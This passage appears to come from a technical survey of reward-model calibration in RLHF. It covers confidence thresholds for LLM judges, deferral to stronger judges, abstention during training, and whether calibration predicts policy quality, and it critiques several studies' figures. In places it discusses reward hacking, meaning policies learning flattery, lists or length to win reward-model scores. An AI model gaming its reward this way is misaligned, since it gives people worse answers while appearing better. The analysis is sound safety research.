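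In tests of image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, temperature scaling greatly improved the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging changed the order. When the test images differed from the training images, the curves fell further below the ideal, and the classifiers assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

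### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer who doesn't trust the stated probabilities can choose the threshold from labelled comparisons. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for language models that judge pairs of responses. The method would also work with a reward model's margins, since it needs only a number that tends to be higher when the verdict is right. It has four steps:

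1. Record the judge's verdict and confidence on about 500 comparisons with human labels.
2. Start with a strict threshold and count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate that fails at most 10% of the time.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound exceeds the target.

Suppose the target error rate is 10% and a threshold accepts 100 of the labelled comparisons. The threshold passes if there are at most five errors among them. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of five or fewer errors would be about 6%, and the chance of six or fewer would be about 12%. A threshold that accepts fewer than 22 comparisons cannot pass even with no errors, so the search has to start at one that accepts at least 22. The guarantee is that for at least 90% of the sets of labelled comparisons a developer might draw, the error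 rate among future accepted verdicts is within the target.

Jung and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows how often the accepted verdicts met the target, followed by the coverage.

| Threshold | Reddit summaries, 90% agreement | Chatbot answers, 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence at face value | 42.0%, 89.6% | 0.1%, 95.2% |
| Lowest one that met the target on the labelled data | 47.5%, 57.7% | 54.4%, 60.9% |
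| Chosen with the upper bound | 90.8%, 55.7% | 91.0%, 63.2% |

The first two rows use GPT-4-turbo. The third uses a cascade in which two weaker models judge first and send the cases they are unsure about to a stronger model. The method in the second row meets the target only about half the time because it leaves no margin for chance variation.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a looser test, which requires the number of errors on the labelled data to be at least one below the target share of accepted verdicts. With 100 accepted verdicts and a target of 10%, it allows nine errors instead of five. It measures confidence by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities, so a judge that simply favours the first response gets a low confidence score. On the benchmark MT-Bench, thresholds that took the judge's confidence at face value gave error rates of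 18% to 25%. SCOPE kept error rates between 9.7% and 9.9% while accepting 25% to 54% of verdicts.

Badshah and colleagues say that the target holds on average over sets of labelled data, however weak the judge is. This can't be true in general. Suppose the verdicts and confidences are random. In about one labelled set in 1,000, the ten most confident verdicts are all right, which passes the test. Half the verdicts the system then accepts are wrong. It accepts nothing for nearly all other sets, so the average error rate among accepted verdicts is 50%. Jung and colleagues' guarantee allows for such accidents because it can fail for up to 10% of labelled sets.

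Both methods assume that future comparisons are exchangeable with the labelled ones, which is no longer true once training changes the policy. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change by setting the threshold on responses from some language models and applying it to responses from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, but nobody had optimized those models against the judge. Like the coverage of conformal intervals, the target holds only on average, so the error rate can be much higher on some kinds of prompt.

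Choosing one response from many is harder than choosing between two. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that confidence in the top choice becomes less reliable at ranking correct choices above errors as the number of candidates grows from 5 to 20. They use conformal prediction to pick a shortlist, usually of about three, and accept the top choice only if it leads the rest of the shortlist by a large enough margin. With ten candidate summaries and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, this method raised coverage from 50% to 64% and the share of runs that met the target from 73% to 96%.

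Some of the figures for the older method cannot be right. For the judge Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues report an average agreement of 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they also say that 54% of runs reached 81%. With that average, the standard deviation would have to be about 4 points or more. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

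Xu and colleagues use deferral while training a policy. Their pairwise reward model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons, divides each raw margin by a factor that grows with the pair's distance from the training data. When this factor exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. A small margin alone doesn't trigger deferral, because Xu and colleagues expect a judge to help little when people disagree.

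They compared this with sending the same number of pairs at random. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of 11,943 comparisons designed to expose a preference for style over content.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
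| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

When 44.1% of pairs are routed to the judge, choosing them by uncertainty achieves 69% of the improvement the judge could provide, compared with 45% for choosing them at random. Most of the gain is in mathematics and code, where the reward model is weakest. On RewardBench, the score is 87.3% with no routing. Routing 42.5% of pairs raises it to 91.6% if they are chosen by uncertainty and 89.1% if they are chosen at random.

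The judge also takes longer on uncertain pairs. Routing 44.1% of RM-Bench to it took 3,007 seconds when pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 2,615 seconds when they were chosen at random. Random routing would have reached about 78% accuracy in 3,007 seconds, so routing by uncertainty is still more accurate for the same judging time. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with routing the pairs with the smallest margins, so these results don't show that distance from the training data is a better signal than the margin.

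They then trained policies on 19,456 prompts with four responses each, which gives six pairs per prompt. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench scores its answers out of 10.

| Routing during training | Pairs routed | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | none | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
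| No routing | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| By uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| At random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| At random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| At random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

These differences are small. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about 2 points in each direction, so the intervals around 29.8%, 28.5% and 28.1% all overlap. Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They ran AlpacaEval three times, but this reduces only evaluation noise, not the variation between training runs.

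Routing by uncertainty beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. But both benchmarks score the same three pairs of policies, and if the two methods were equally good, uncertainty routing would still win all three comparisons one time in eight. Randomly routing 6.4% of pairs scored 1.6 points lower on Arena-Hard than no routing, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model. Either a difference that large can arise by chance, or adding the judge's verdicts does some harm. No run sent every pair to the judge, so it is unclear how much routing could have improved the scores.

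### Confident errors never reach the judge

Deferral can correct only the errors that the uncertainty estimate flags. A reward model that learned to favour lists from its training data may prefer them by a large margin on pairs that closely resemble those data. The system then accepts the preference without deferring, as it would if the members of an ensemble all shared the error. Routing uncertain pairs to a judge can even steer a policy toward such errors, because the judge rejects tricks that are unfamiliar to the reward model while familiar ones are still rewarded.

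One result from Xu and colleagues fits this pattern. In RewardBench's safety category, sending 42.5% of all pairs to the judge at random gave 91.6% accuracy, but choosing them by uncertainty gave only 90.0%, barely above the 89.4% without routing. We would expect this if the reward model were confident about most of its safety errors, though the difference is small enough to be chance. As with self-labelled pairs, checking a random sample of the accepted pairs could reveal such errors.

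### How much weight a verdict should carry

DeepSeek-R1 outputs only a winner or a tie, but the training algorithm needs a margin. Xu and colleagues describe a win as a preference with a probability close to 1. In their experiments, they gave every win a margin of 2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 88%, and every tie a margin of 0.

A fixed margin of 2 corresponds to an 88.1% chance that the judge is right, which happens to match its average accuracy on RM-Bench. But the judge is right on 95.7% of the mathematics comparisons there and only 76.8% of the chat comparisons, so the correct margins would be about 3.1 and 1.2. The fixed margin is therefore right on average but too low for mathematics and too high for chat. It may also be too high for a policy's own responses, which can be harder to tell apart than a benchmark's.

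An overconfident verdict from the judge can outweigh the other comparisons. In this algorithm, a response's advantage is its average margin over the other three responses to the prompt. Suppose the reward model gives a response margins of 0.5 and 0.4 over two of them, and the judge decides the third comparison by a margin of about 2. The advantage is 0.97 if the judge favours the response and −0.37 if it doesn't, so this one verdict decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. If the judge's margin were 1.2, the two advantages would be 0.70 and −0.10.

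A developer could avoid the fixed margin by using a judge that reports probabilities and converting each one to log odds. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that assigns probabilities to a list of options in about 0.09 seconds, with an ECE of 2.0% on a hidden test set. That test covers many kinds of decision, so the figure may not hold for comparisons between a policy's responses.

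Allahyar and colleagues also distinguish deferral, which the application imposes after it receives the probabilities, from explicit abstention, in which "I don't know" is one of the options. DeepSeek-R1's tie is close to an explicit abstention, since the prompt allows it only if the judge cannot tell which response is better. Giving a tie a margin of 0 treats the judge's failure to distinguish the responses as evidence that they are equally good.

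### Abstaining during training

When a system abstains on a user's question, the user gets no answer, but dropping a comparison in a training loop changes what the policy learns. Suppose a response has margins of 1.2 and 0.9 over two others, and the system drops the third comparison. Counting the missing margin as 0 gives an advantage of 0.70, while averaging the remaining two gives 1.05. Both methods involve a guess about the missing margin, and if its true value was −1.5, the advantage should have been 0.20.

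Dropping uncertain comparisons can also discard useful information. If the reward model is right on 60% of 1,000 such comparisons and its errors don't favour any one kind of response, the 600 right verdicts outweigh the 400 wrong ones, and training on all of them still helps. But if the 400 errors all favour lists, the policy learns to write lists. A confidence of 60% is accurate in both cases, so the developer can't use it to decide whether to abstain. Pan and colleagues use a softer form of abstention, giving uncertain responses less weight instead of dropping them.

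Abstention also changes which prompts the policy learns from. If the system drops all six pairs for a prompt, that prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. This happens most often where the reward model had little similar training data. The system also drops contested questions more often. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs where the judges abstained, compared with 90.2% on pairs where they did not.

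Deferral preserves the learning signal but requires enough capacity to answer the queries. Xu and colleagues had 1,536 comparisons per batch and could send the judge at most 200 requests per minute. Routing 18% of the pairs to the judge took about 276 requests. They suggest adjusting the threshold during training to stay within such a limit, but the threshold then depends on the limit rather than on how serious errors would be. If the policy moves toward unfamiliar responses, more pairs become uncertain while the limit stays the same, so the system has to accept the reward model's verdicts on pairs that it would have deferred earlier in training.

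## Do calibration gains actually reduce overoptimization?

Penalties, cautious selection, preference queries and deferral should all work better when a reward model's uncertainty is right. To show that better calibration reduces overoptimization in practice, an experiment has to meet three requirements:

- It changes the reward model's calibration.
- It keeps the reward model's ranking accuracy about the same.
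- It measures true quality at several points as optimization increases.

Comparisons that test the effect of calibration have to hold accuracy fixed, because Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models also tend to be more accurate. A well-calibrated model may therefore beat a poorly calibrated one only because it ranks responses better. Since the link is imperfect, researchers could look for pairs of existing models that differ in calibration but not in accuracy.

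Measuring true quality at only one point in training can be misleading. Suppose one policy reaches a 50% win rate at step 600 and falls to 42% by step 1,000, while another climbs slowly to 45% by step 1,000. A test at step 1,000 favours the second policy, but it may just have learned more slowly and not yet begun to decline. Calibration also needs to be measured repeatedly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that a reward model's scores drift as the policy trains, which invalidates a correction fitted to an earlier checkpoint.

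Some improvements in calibration necessarily change the ranking. In the earlier example of flattery, a reward model with response-level calibration would lower the flattering responses from 0.8 to 0.17, which puts them below the responses that score 0.2. It would then be both better calibrated and more accurate. Researchers who use an uncertainty penalty can separate the effects of calibration and accuracy by keeping the mean scores fixed and changing only the variances, for example by shuffling them among the responses to each prompt. The average penalty would stay the same, but the variances would no longer show which scores to distrust. If training worked just as well with shuffled variances, the benefit could not have come from that information.

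### Other explanations for a gain

An ensemble can beat a single reward model because its mean score is more accurate, and this seems to explain most of the benefit that Eisenstein and colleagues measured. The right baseline for a penalized ensemble is therefore the mean score of the same ensemble.

A penalty may also act like a stronger KL term. If it discourages unfamiliar responses, the policy stays closer to its starting point, whether or not those are the right responses to penalize. As with shrunken margins, researchers have to retune β for the baseline or compare policies at the same KL divergence.

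A third possibility is that the gain comes from tuning λ on the gold model. Suppose someone tries ten values of λ that all work equally well, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. By chance, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than average. Fresh test prompts and repeated runs would remove this bias, but the tuned method would still have used gold scores that an untuned baseline did not.

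*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a method that explicitly uses such scores. It reduces reward hacking by pooling models with adjustable weights, chosen to give the highest gold reward on a small set of "calibration samples". This may well produce better responses, but it doesn't correct any stated probability or variance. A fair baseline would use the same gold scores to choose its β or its stopping point.

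Few experiments vary only the correction. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports 16 training runs that differed in a linear correction inside a reward for the performance of generated code. The choice of correction had little effect on how often the trained models' code was correct, with differences about as large as the 1 to 2.5 points by which repeated runs varied. This agrees with the earlier analysis of global corrections, but the reward was not a learned model's probability, so the result is weak evidence about response-level calibration.

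### SWE-RM and the argument from biased gradients

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) argues that calibration matters for reinforcement learning. Its reward models judge coding agents, which edit files and run commands to fix a reported problem in a software project. The reward model reads the full record of an attempt and predicts YES or NO for whether the agent solved the problem. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so researchers can compare it directly with unit test results.

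When two small-scale reward models, A and B, each picked the best of several attempts, the agent's success rate rose by almost the same amount, 4.7 points with A and 4.5 with B. In reinforcement learning, however, training with A led to steady improvement, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. A's calibration error was about a third of B's.

But A also ranked attempts better. Its AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, was 0.095 higher than B's. The models also learned from different data, though each saw 20,000 attempts. A's attempts came from a mix of agents and datasets, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one dataset and from agents other than the one being judged, with four failures for every success. Calibration is only one of several differences that could explain the collapse.

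Shum and colleagues support their interpretation with a mathematical argument. Policy-gradient training changes the policy by the average, over its attempts, of

score × the change in weights that makes the attempt more likely.

The ideal update would replace the score with 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. If the reward model is calibrated, 70% of the attempts that score 0.7 are correct. Shum and colleagues conclude that the update using the score then equals the ideal update on average, and that calibration error therefore measures the bias the reward model introduces.

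A perfectly calibrated reward model can still produce the wrong average update. A model that gives every attempt the policy's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its average update is zero because equal rewards favour no attempt over another. The ideal update is nonzero whenever some attempts are better than others.

The flattery example shows a less obvious failure, in which the scores pass the calibration test but training still reinforces flattery. If the average score is 0.5, training pushes the policy with a strength of 0.3 toward every response that scores 0.8. The correct strengths would be +0.37 for ordinary responses, which are right 87% of the time, and −0.33 for flattering ones, which are right 17% of the time. These average 0.3 in a mix of 90% ordinary and 10% flattering responses. The argument would work if the scores were right on average within each group of responses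 that the gradient affects differently, which amounts to response-level calibration.

Shum and colleagues' claim that miscalibration always makes the updates more variable is also not true in general. Halving every score of a calibrated model would make it miscalibrated but cut the variance of the updates to a quarter.

In their main experiment, they trained an agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B with different rewards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the agent solved 54.8% when trained on both unit tests and SWE-RM, their final reward model, compared with 51.8% when trained on unit tests alone. The table shows results on four other benchmarks.

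| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Unit tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated model did far worse than the others, but it had also learned from only 5,000 attempts, all from one dataset, whereas SWE-RM learned from about 100,000 from several. Shum and colleagues describe the poorly calibrated model as similar to SWE-RM at picking the best attempt but with a lower AUC. The experiment shows that a reward model can do well in best-of-n and still ruin reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that calibration was the reason, because the models also differed in training data and AUC.

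Simple overconfidence is an unlikely cause because Shum and colleagues trained with GSPO, which, like GRPO, normally standardizes rewards within each group of attempts. When the score is the only reward, standardizing means that only errors in the order or relative spacing of the scores affect training. A low AUC suggests errors in the order.

Their study of training data contains a pair of models better suited to testing calibration. They kept the amount of data fixed and changed the ratio of successes to failures, then scored attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max.

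| Successes to failures in the training data | AUC | ECE | Tasks solved by the best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The two models rank attempts about equally well, but the second has more than three times the calibration error. It was trained on eight failures for every success, so its scores are presumably too low. Training one policy against each model would have tested the effect of calibration with ranking nearly unchanged, but Shum and colleagues used the comparison to choose SWE-RM's training data instead. The test would have been imperfect, because they computed AUC over attempts at all 500 tasks together. AUC therefore partly measures how well a model separates easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help it rank attempts at the same task. Also, if the second model's scores are too low by a similar amount everywhere,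 standardization would remove most of the error, and the two policies would probably differ little.

### A calibrated judge as the reward

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, from FuturixAI, follows calibration through training more closely than any other study here. Its reward comes from a decision model, a language model with an added output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of options. The researchers give the model a mathematics problem and an answer, and ask whether the final answer is correct. They ask twice, with the options in opposite orders, and average the two probabilities to remove any bias toward the option listed first.

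They then correct the averaged probability p with

reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b).

They chose a and b using 1,024 labelled answers written by four other language models, and kept both fixed during training. With a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, a stated 80% becomes 71%. For comparison, they built an ordinary judge from the same language model, with the same prompt and correction procedure, and used its next-word probabilities. Its correction was larger, turning 80% into 55%.

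The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps on 5,584 problems. One run used coin flips as the reward, because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Another used the answer key as the reward. Neither judge saw the answer key, but the researchers recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers in each run was correct, so they could measure each judge's calibration on the answers of the policy it was training. They tested the trained policies on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

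| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | ECE during training | AUC during training | Average reward minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – | – | – |
| Coin flips | 72.8% | – | – | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.943 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.956 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – | – |

Rewards from the decision model raised accuracy by 4.65 points, about as much as rewards from the answer key. Coin-flip rewards raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.65 points, so the improvement came from the content of the reward. The decision model's calibration also carried over well from the four other models' answers to the policy's own.

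The result for calibration is weaker. The policy trained with the decision model finished 1.3 points ahead of the one trained with the ordinary judge, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Halfway through training, it was 0.9 points behind. Each reward had only one training run, and testing one checkpoint twice gave results almost a point apart. The researchers therefore make no claim about which judge produces a better policy. Even a clear lead would not have shown that calibration was responsible, because the decision model also ranked answers better.

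In an offline comparison, the researchers calibrated both judges and an ordinary reward model on the same 100 labels, so that none had an advantage from more data. On answers to five kinds of checkable task, the two judges were then about equally well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.058 for the decision model and 0.059 for the ordinary judge. The decision model was still better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.71 for the ordinary judge.

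The researchers also use ranking to explain why the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy. The policy answered each problem eight times per step, and training compared those eight answers. In 57% of these groups the answers were all right or all wrong, so neither judge could provide a useful signal. The decision model's better ranking could help only in the other 43%. When exactly one answer in a group was right, the decision model ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the ordinary judge 52.3%.

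The last column of the table measures the gap between reward and truth. Overoptimization would push this gap upward, as the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted. The gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for the decision model and was also negative throughout for the ordinary judge, so both judges' average rewards were always too low. A shortfall that is equal for every answer to a problem would cancel out. Neither judge showed overoptimization within 100 steps, so there was none for better calibration to prevent.

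A run with the decision model's uncorrected probabilities would have isolated the effect of the two-parameter correction. The correction never changes which of two answers scores higher, and its effect would probably have been small. For example, if the decision model assigns a probability of 90% to a right answer and 20% to a wrong one, the correction changes these to 85% and 12%, which widens the gap only from 70 to 73 percentage points.

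A second experiment used 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The decision model was overconfident on these problems, predicting an average 28% chance of a correct answer when only 17% were correct. The reward also included partial credit for the steps before the first error. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH-500, against 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, because wrong answers received an average reward of 0.41 and right ones only 0.73. But partial credit raises the reward of wrong answers by design, and the decision model ranked answers less well on these problems, with an AUC of 0.89. The researchers propose recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, which would show whether calibration alone removes the shortfall.

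### From checkable answers to open-ended preferences

SWE-RM and the decision model both judge answers that a program can check. Each answer is right or wrong, so a probability of 80% for a single response has a clear meaning. Preference comparisons fix scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and people may disagree about which response is better. A developer could give a single score meaning by comparing each response with a fixed reference response, but the probability would then depend on the reference and on who judges.

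Checking calibration during training also takes far less human work when a program supplies the labels. To track the gap between reward and truth for open-ended responses, a developer might collect 1,000 human comparisons at each of five checkpoints, which would measure each win rate to within about 3 percentage points. At five minutes per comparison, the figure Gleave and Irving used for summaries, this would take one person about ten weeks of full-time work. A large developer could manage that, but would learn only the average win rate at each checkpoint. Finding the kinds of response that the reward model overrates would take many more labels.

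Even among checkable tasks, one correction does not suit every domain. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the correction fitted on mathematics lowered the decision model's ECE in all four other domains, but on code it was still 0.142. Code answers that the model rated above 90% were right only 74% of the time, perhaps because a judge that doesn't run the code misses rare cases in which the code fails. The same procedure raised the ordinary judge's ECE in all four domains, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on following precise instructions.

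The decision model's advantage may not extend to preferences. With equal calibration labels, an ordinary reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs gave much better probabilities than the decision model on two benchmarks of preferred and rejected responses. On RM-Bench, its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.079, compared with 0.160 for the decision model.

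Some of the lessons carry over to open-ended tasks because they depend on the training algorithm, not the task. A constant error within a group still cancels, and a reward model still has to rank the policy's own responses to the same prompt. The absence of reward hacking in 100 steps of mathematics training is a much weaker guide, because there are more ways for an open-ended response to score well with a judge without being better, such as flattery, length or lists.

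### Which measurements predict the trained policy?

Another approach is to measure many reward models, train a policy with each and see which measurement best predicts the result. This can't prove that calibration causes an improvement, but a strong correlation would suggest that it does.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use real human judgments to compare models trained with different reward models. (Their benchmark later supplied the calibration labels for *Calibrated Decision Rewards*.) They used each of nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes.

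Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best. The published figures give a correlation of 0.71 between accuracy and the final Arena score, though with only nine models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Frick and colleagues also computed a Brier score for each reward model, which had a correlation of only −0.06 with the Arena score. But this Brier score measures confidence about which of two language models is better overall, not about which of two responses is better, so it doesn't test the calibration that reward optimization would use.

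Their training method could not have revealed a benefit from calibrated margins. The preferred response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected one came from a random position in the ranking, so any increasing transformation of the scores would have produced the same training data.

The correlation with the Arena score rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. This is evidence that averages hide important errors, but it concerns accuracy rather than calibration, and the higher correlation may be partly due to the number of measurements they tried.

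In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested calibration itself. They trained ten reward models on the same data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured policy regret, the loss in gold score from optimizing the other model instead of the gold model. They optimized with best-of-n, using 1,280 responses, and with PPO without a KL term.

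With five test responses per prompt, the rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO. For expected calibration error (ECE), it was 0.17 and 0.06. This is the clearest evidence that average calibration error predicts little about the trained policy.

We would also expect this result from the earlier analysis. The scale of the scores doesn't affect best-of-n, and PPO without a KL term has no β to trade off against that scale. The gold model's preferences also contained no randomness, so a reward model that correctly predicted disagreement among people would have counted as underconfident. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from calibration when an uncertainty penalty or a deferral threshold uses the probabilities. It also doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because flipping labels changes accuracy too.

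Accuracy is also an imperfect guide. If a reward model's only error were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of a gain in score was real. At 75% accuracy, for example, half of the gain would be real. Wen and colleagues found that actual reward models did not follow this relation. In best-of-n with one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as selection became stronger. With another gold model, it fell noticeably for nearly every reward model, including some with similar accuracy. The harm-weighted accuracy of Shang and colleagues, described earlier, is only a partial remedy.

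*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark scores with results on a larger scale. When 113 reward models were used to pick the best of 16 responses on seven kinds of task, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, benchmark scores identified only the weakest. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as they came from the same family of language models as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. High-scoring reward models built on a different starting model from the policy's often gave poor results.

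Malik and colleagues did not test ECE. Their closest test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. These questions test the spacing of the scores as well as their order, and performance on them correlated less with later results than performance on most other parts of the benchmark. They also reported only the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any later decline, so we can't tell from their results which reward models led to more overoptimization.

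### How the studies compare

None of the studies in the table meets all three requirements. Coste and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues measured true quality under increasing optimization, but none of them changed calibration while holding accuracy fixed. Neither Pan and colleagues nor *RewardUQ* reported any trained policies.

| Study | Measured calibration | Varied calibration alone | Measured overoptimization |
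|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Yes | No | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes, on held-out comparisons | No | Yes, with a second reward model |
| Coste and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | No, only agreement between reward models | No | Yes |
| Zhai and colleagues | Yes, but the ECE is hard to interpret | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | Yes, in best-of-n |
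| Sun and colleagues | No, only trends in average uncertainty | No | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | No | No | Yes, in best-of-n |
| Pan and colleagues | Partly, on familiar kinds of response | No | No |
| *RewardUQ* | Yes | No | No |
| Frick and colleagues | Only for rankings of language models | No | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | No, accuracy changed too | Yes |
| Malik and colleagues | No, only the spacing of some scores | No | No, only the best checkpoint |
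| *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* | Not for probabilities | Only a linear correction to the reward | No, only correctness |
| Shum and colleagues | Yes | No, ranking and training data changed too | Yes |
| *Calibrated Decision Rewards* | Yes, throughout training | No, ranking changed too | Yes, but none appeared |
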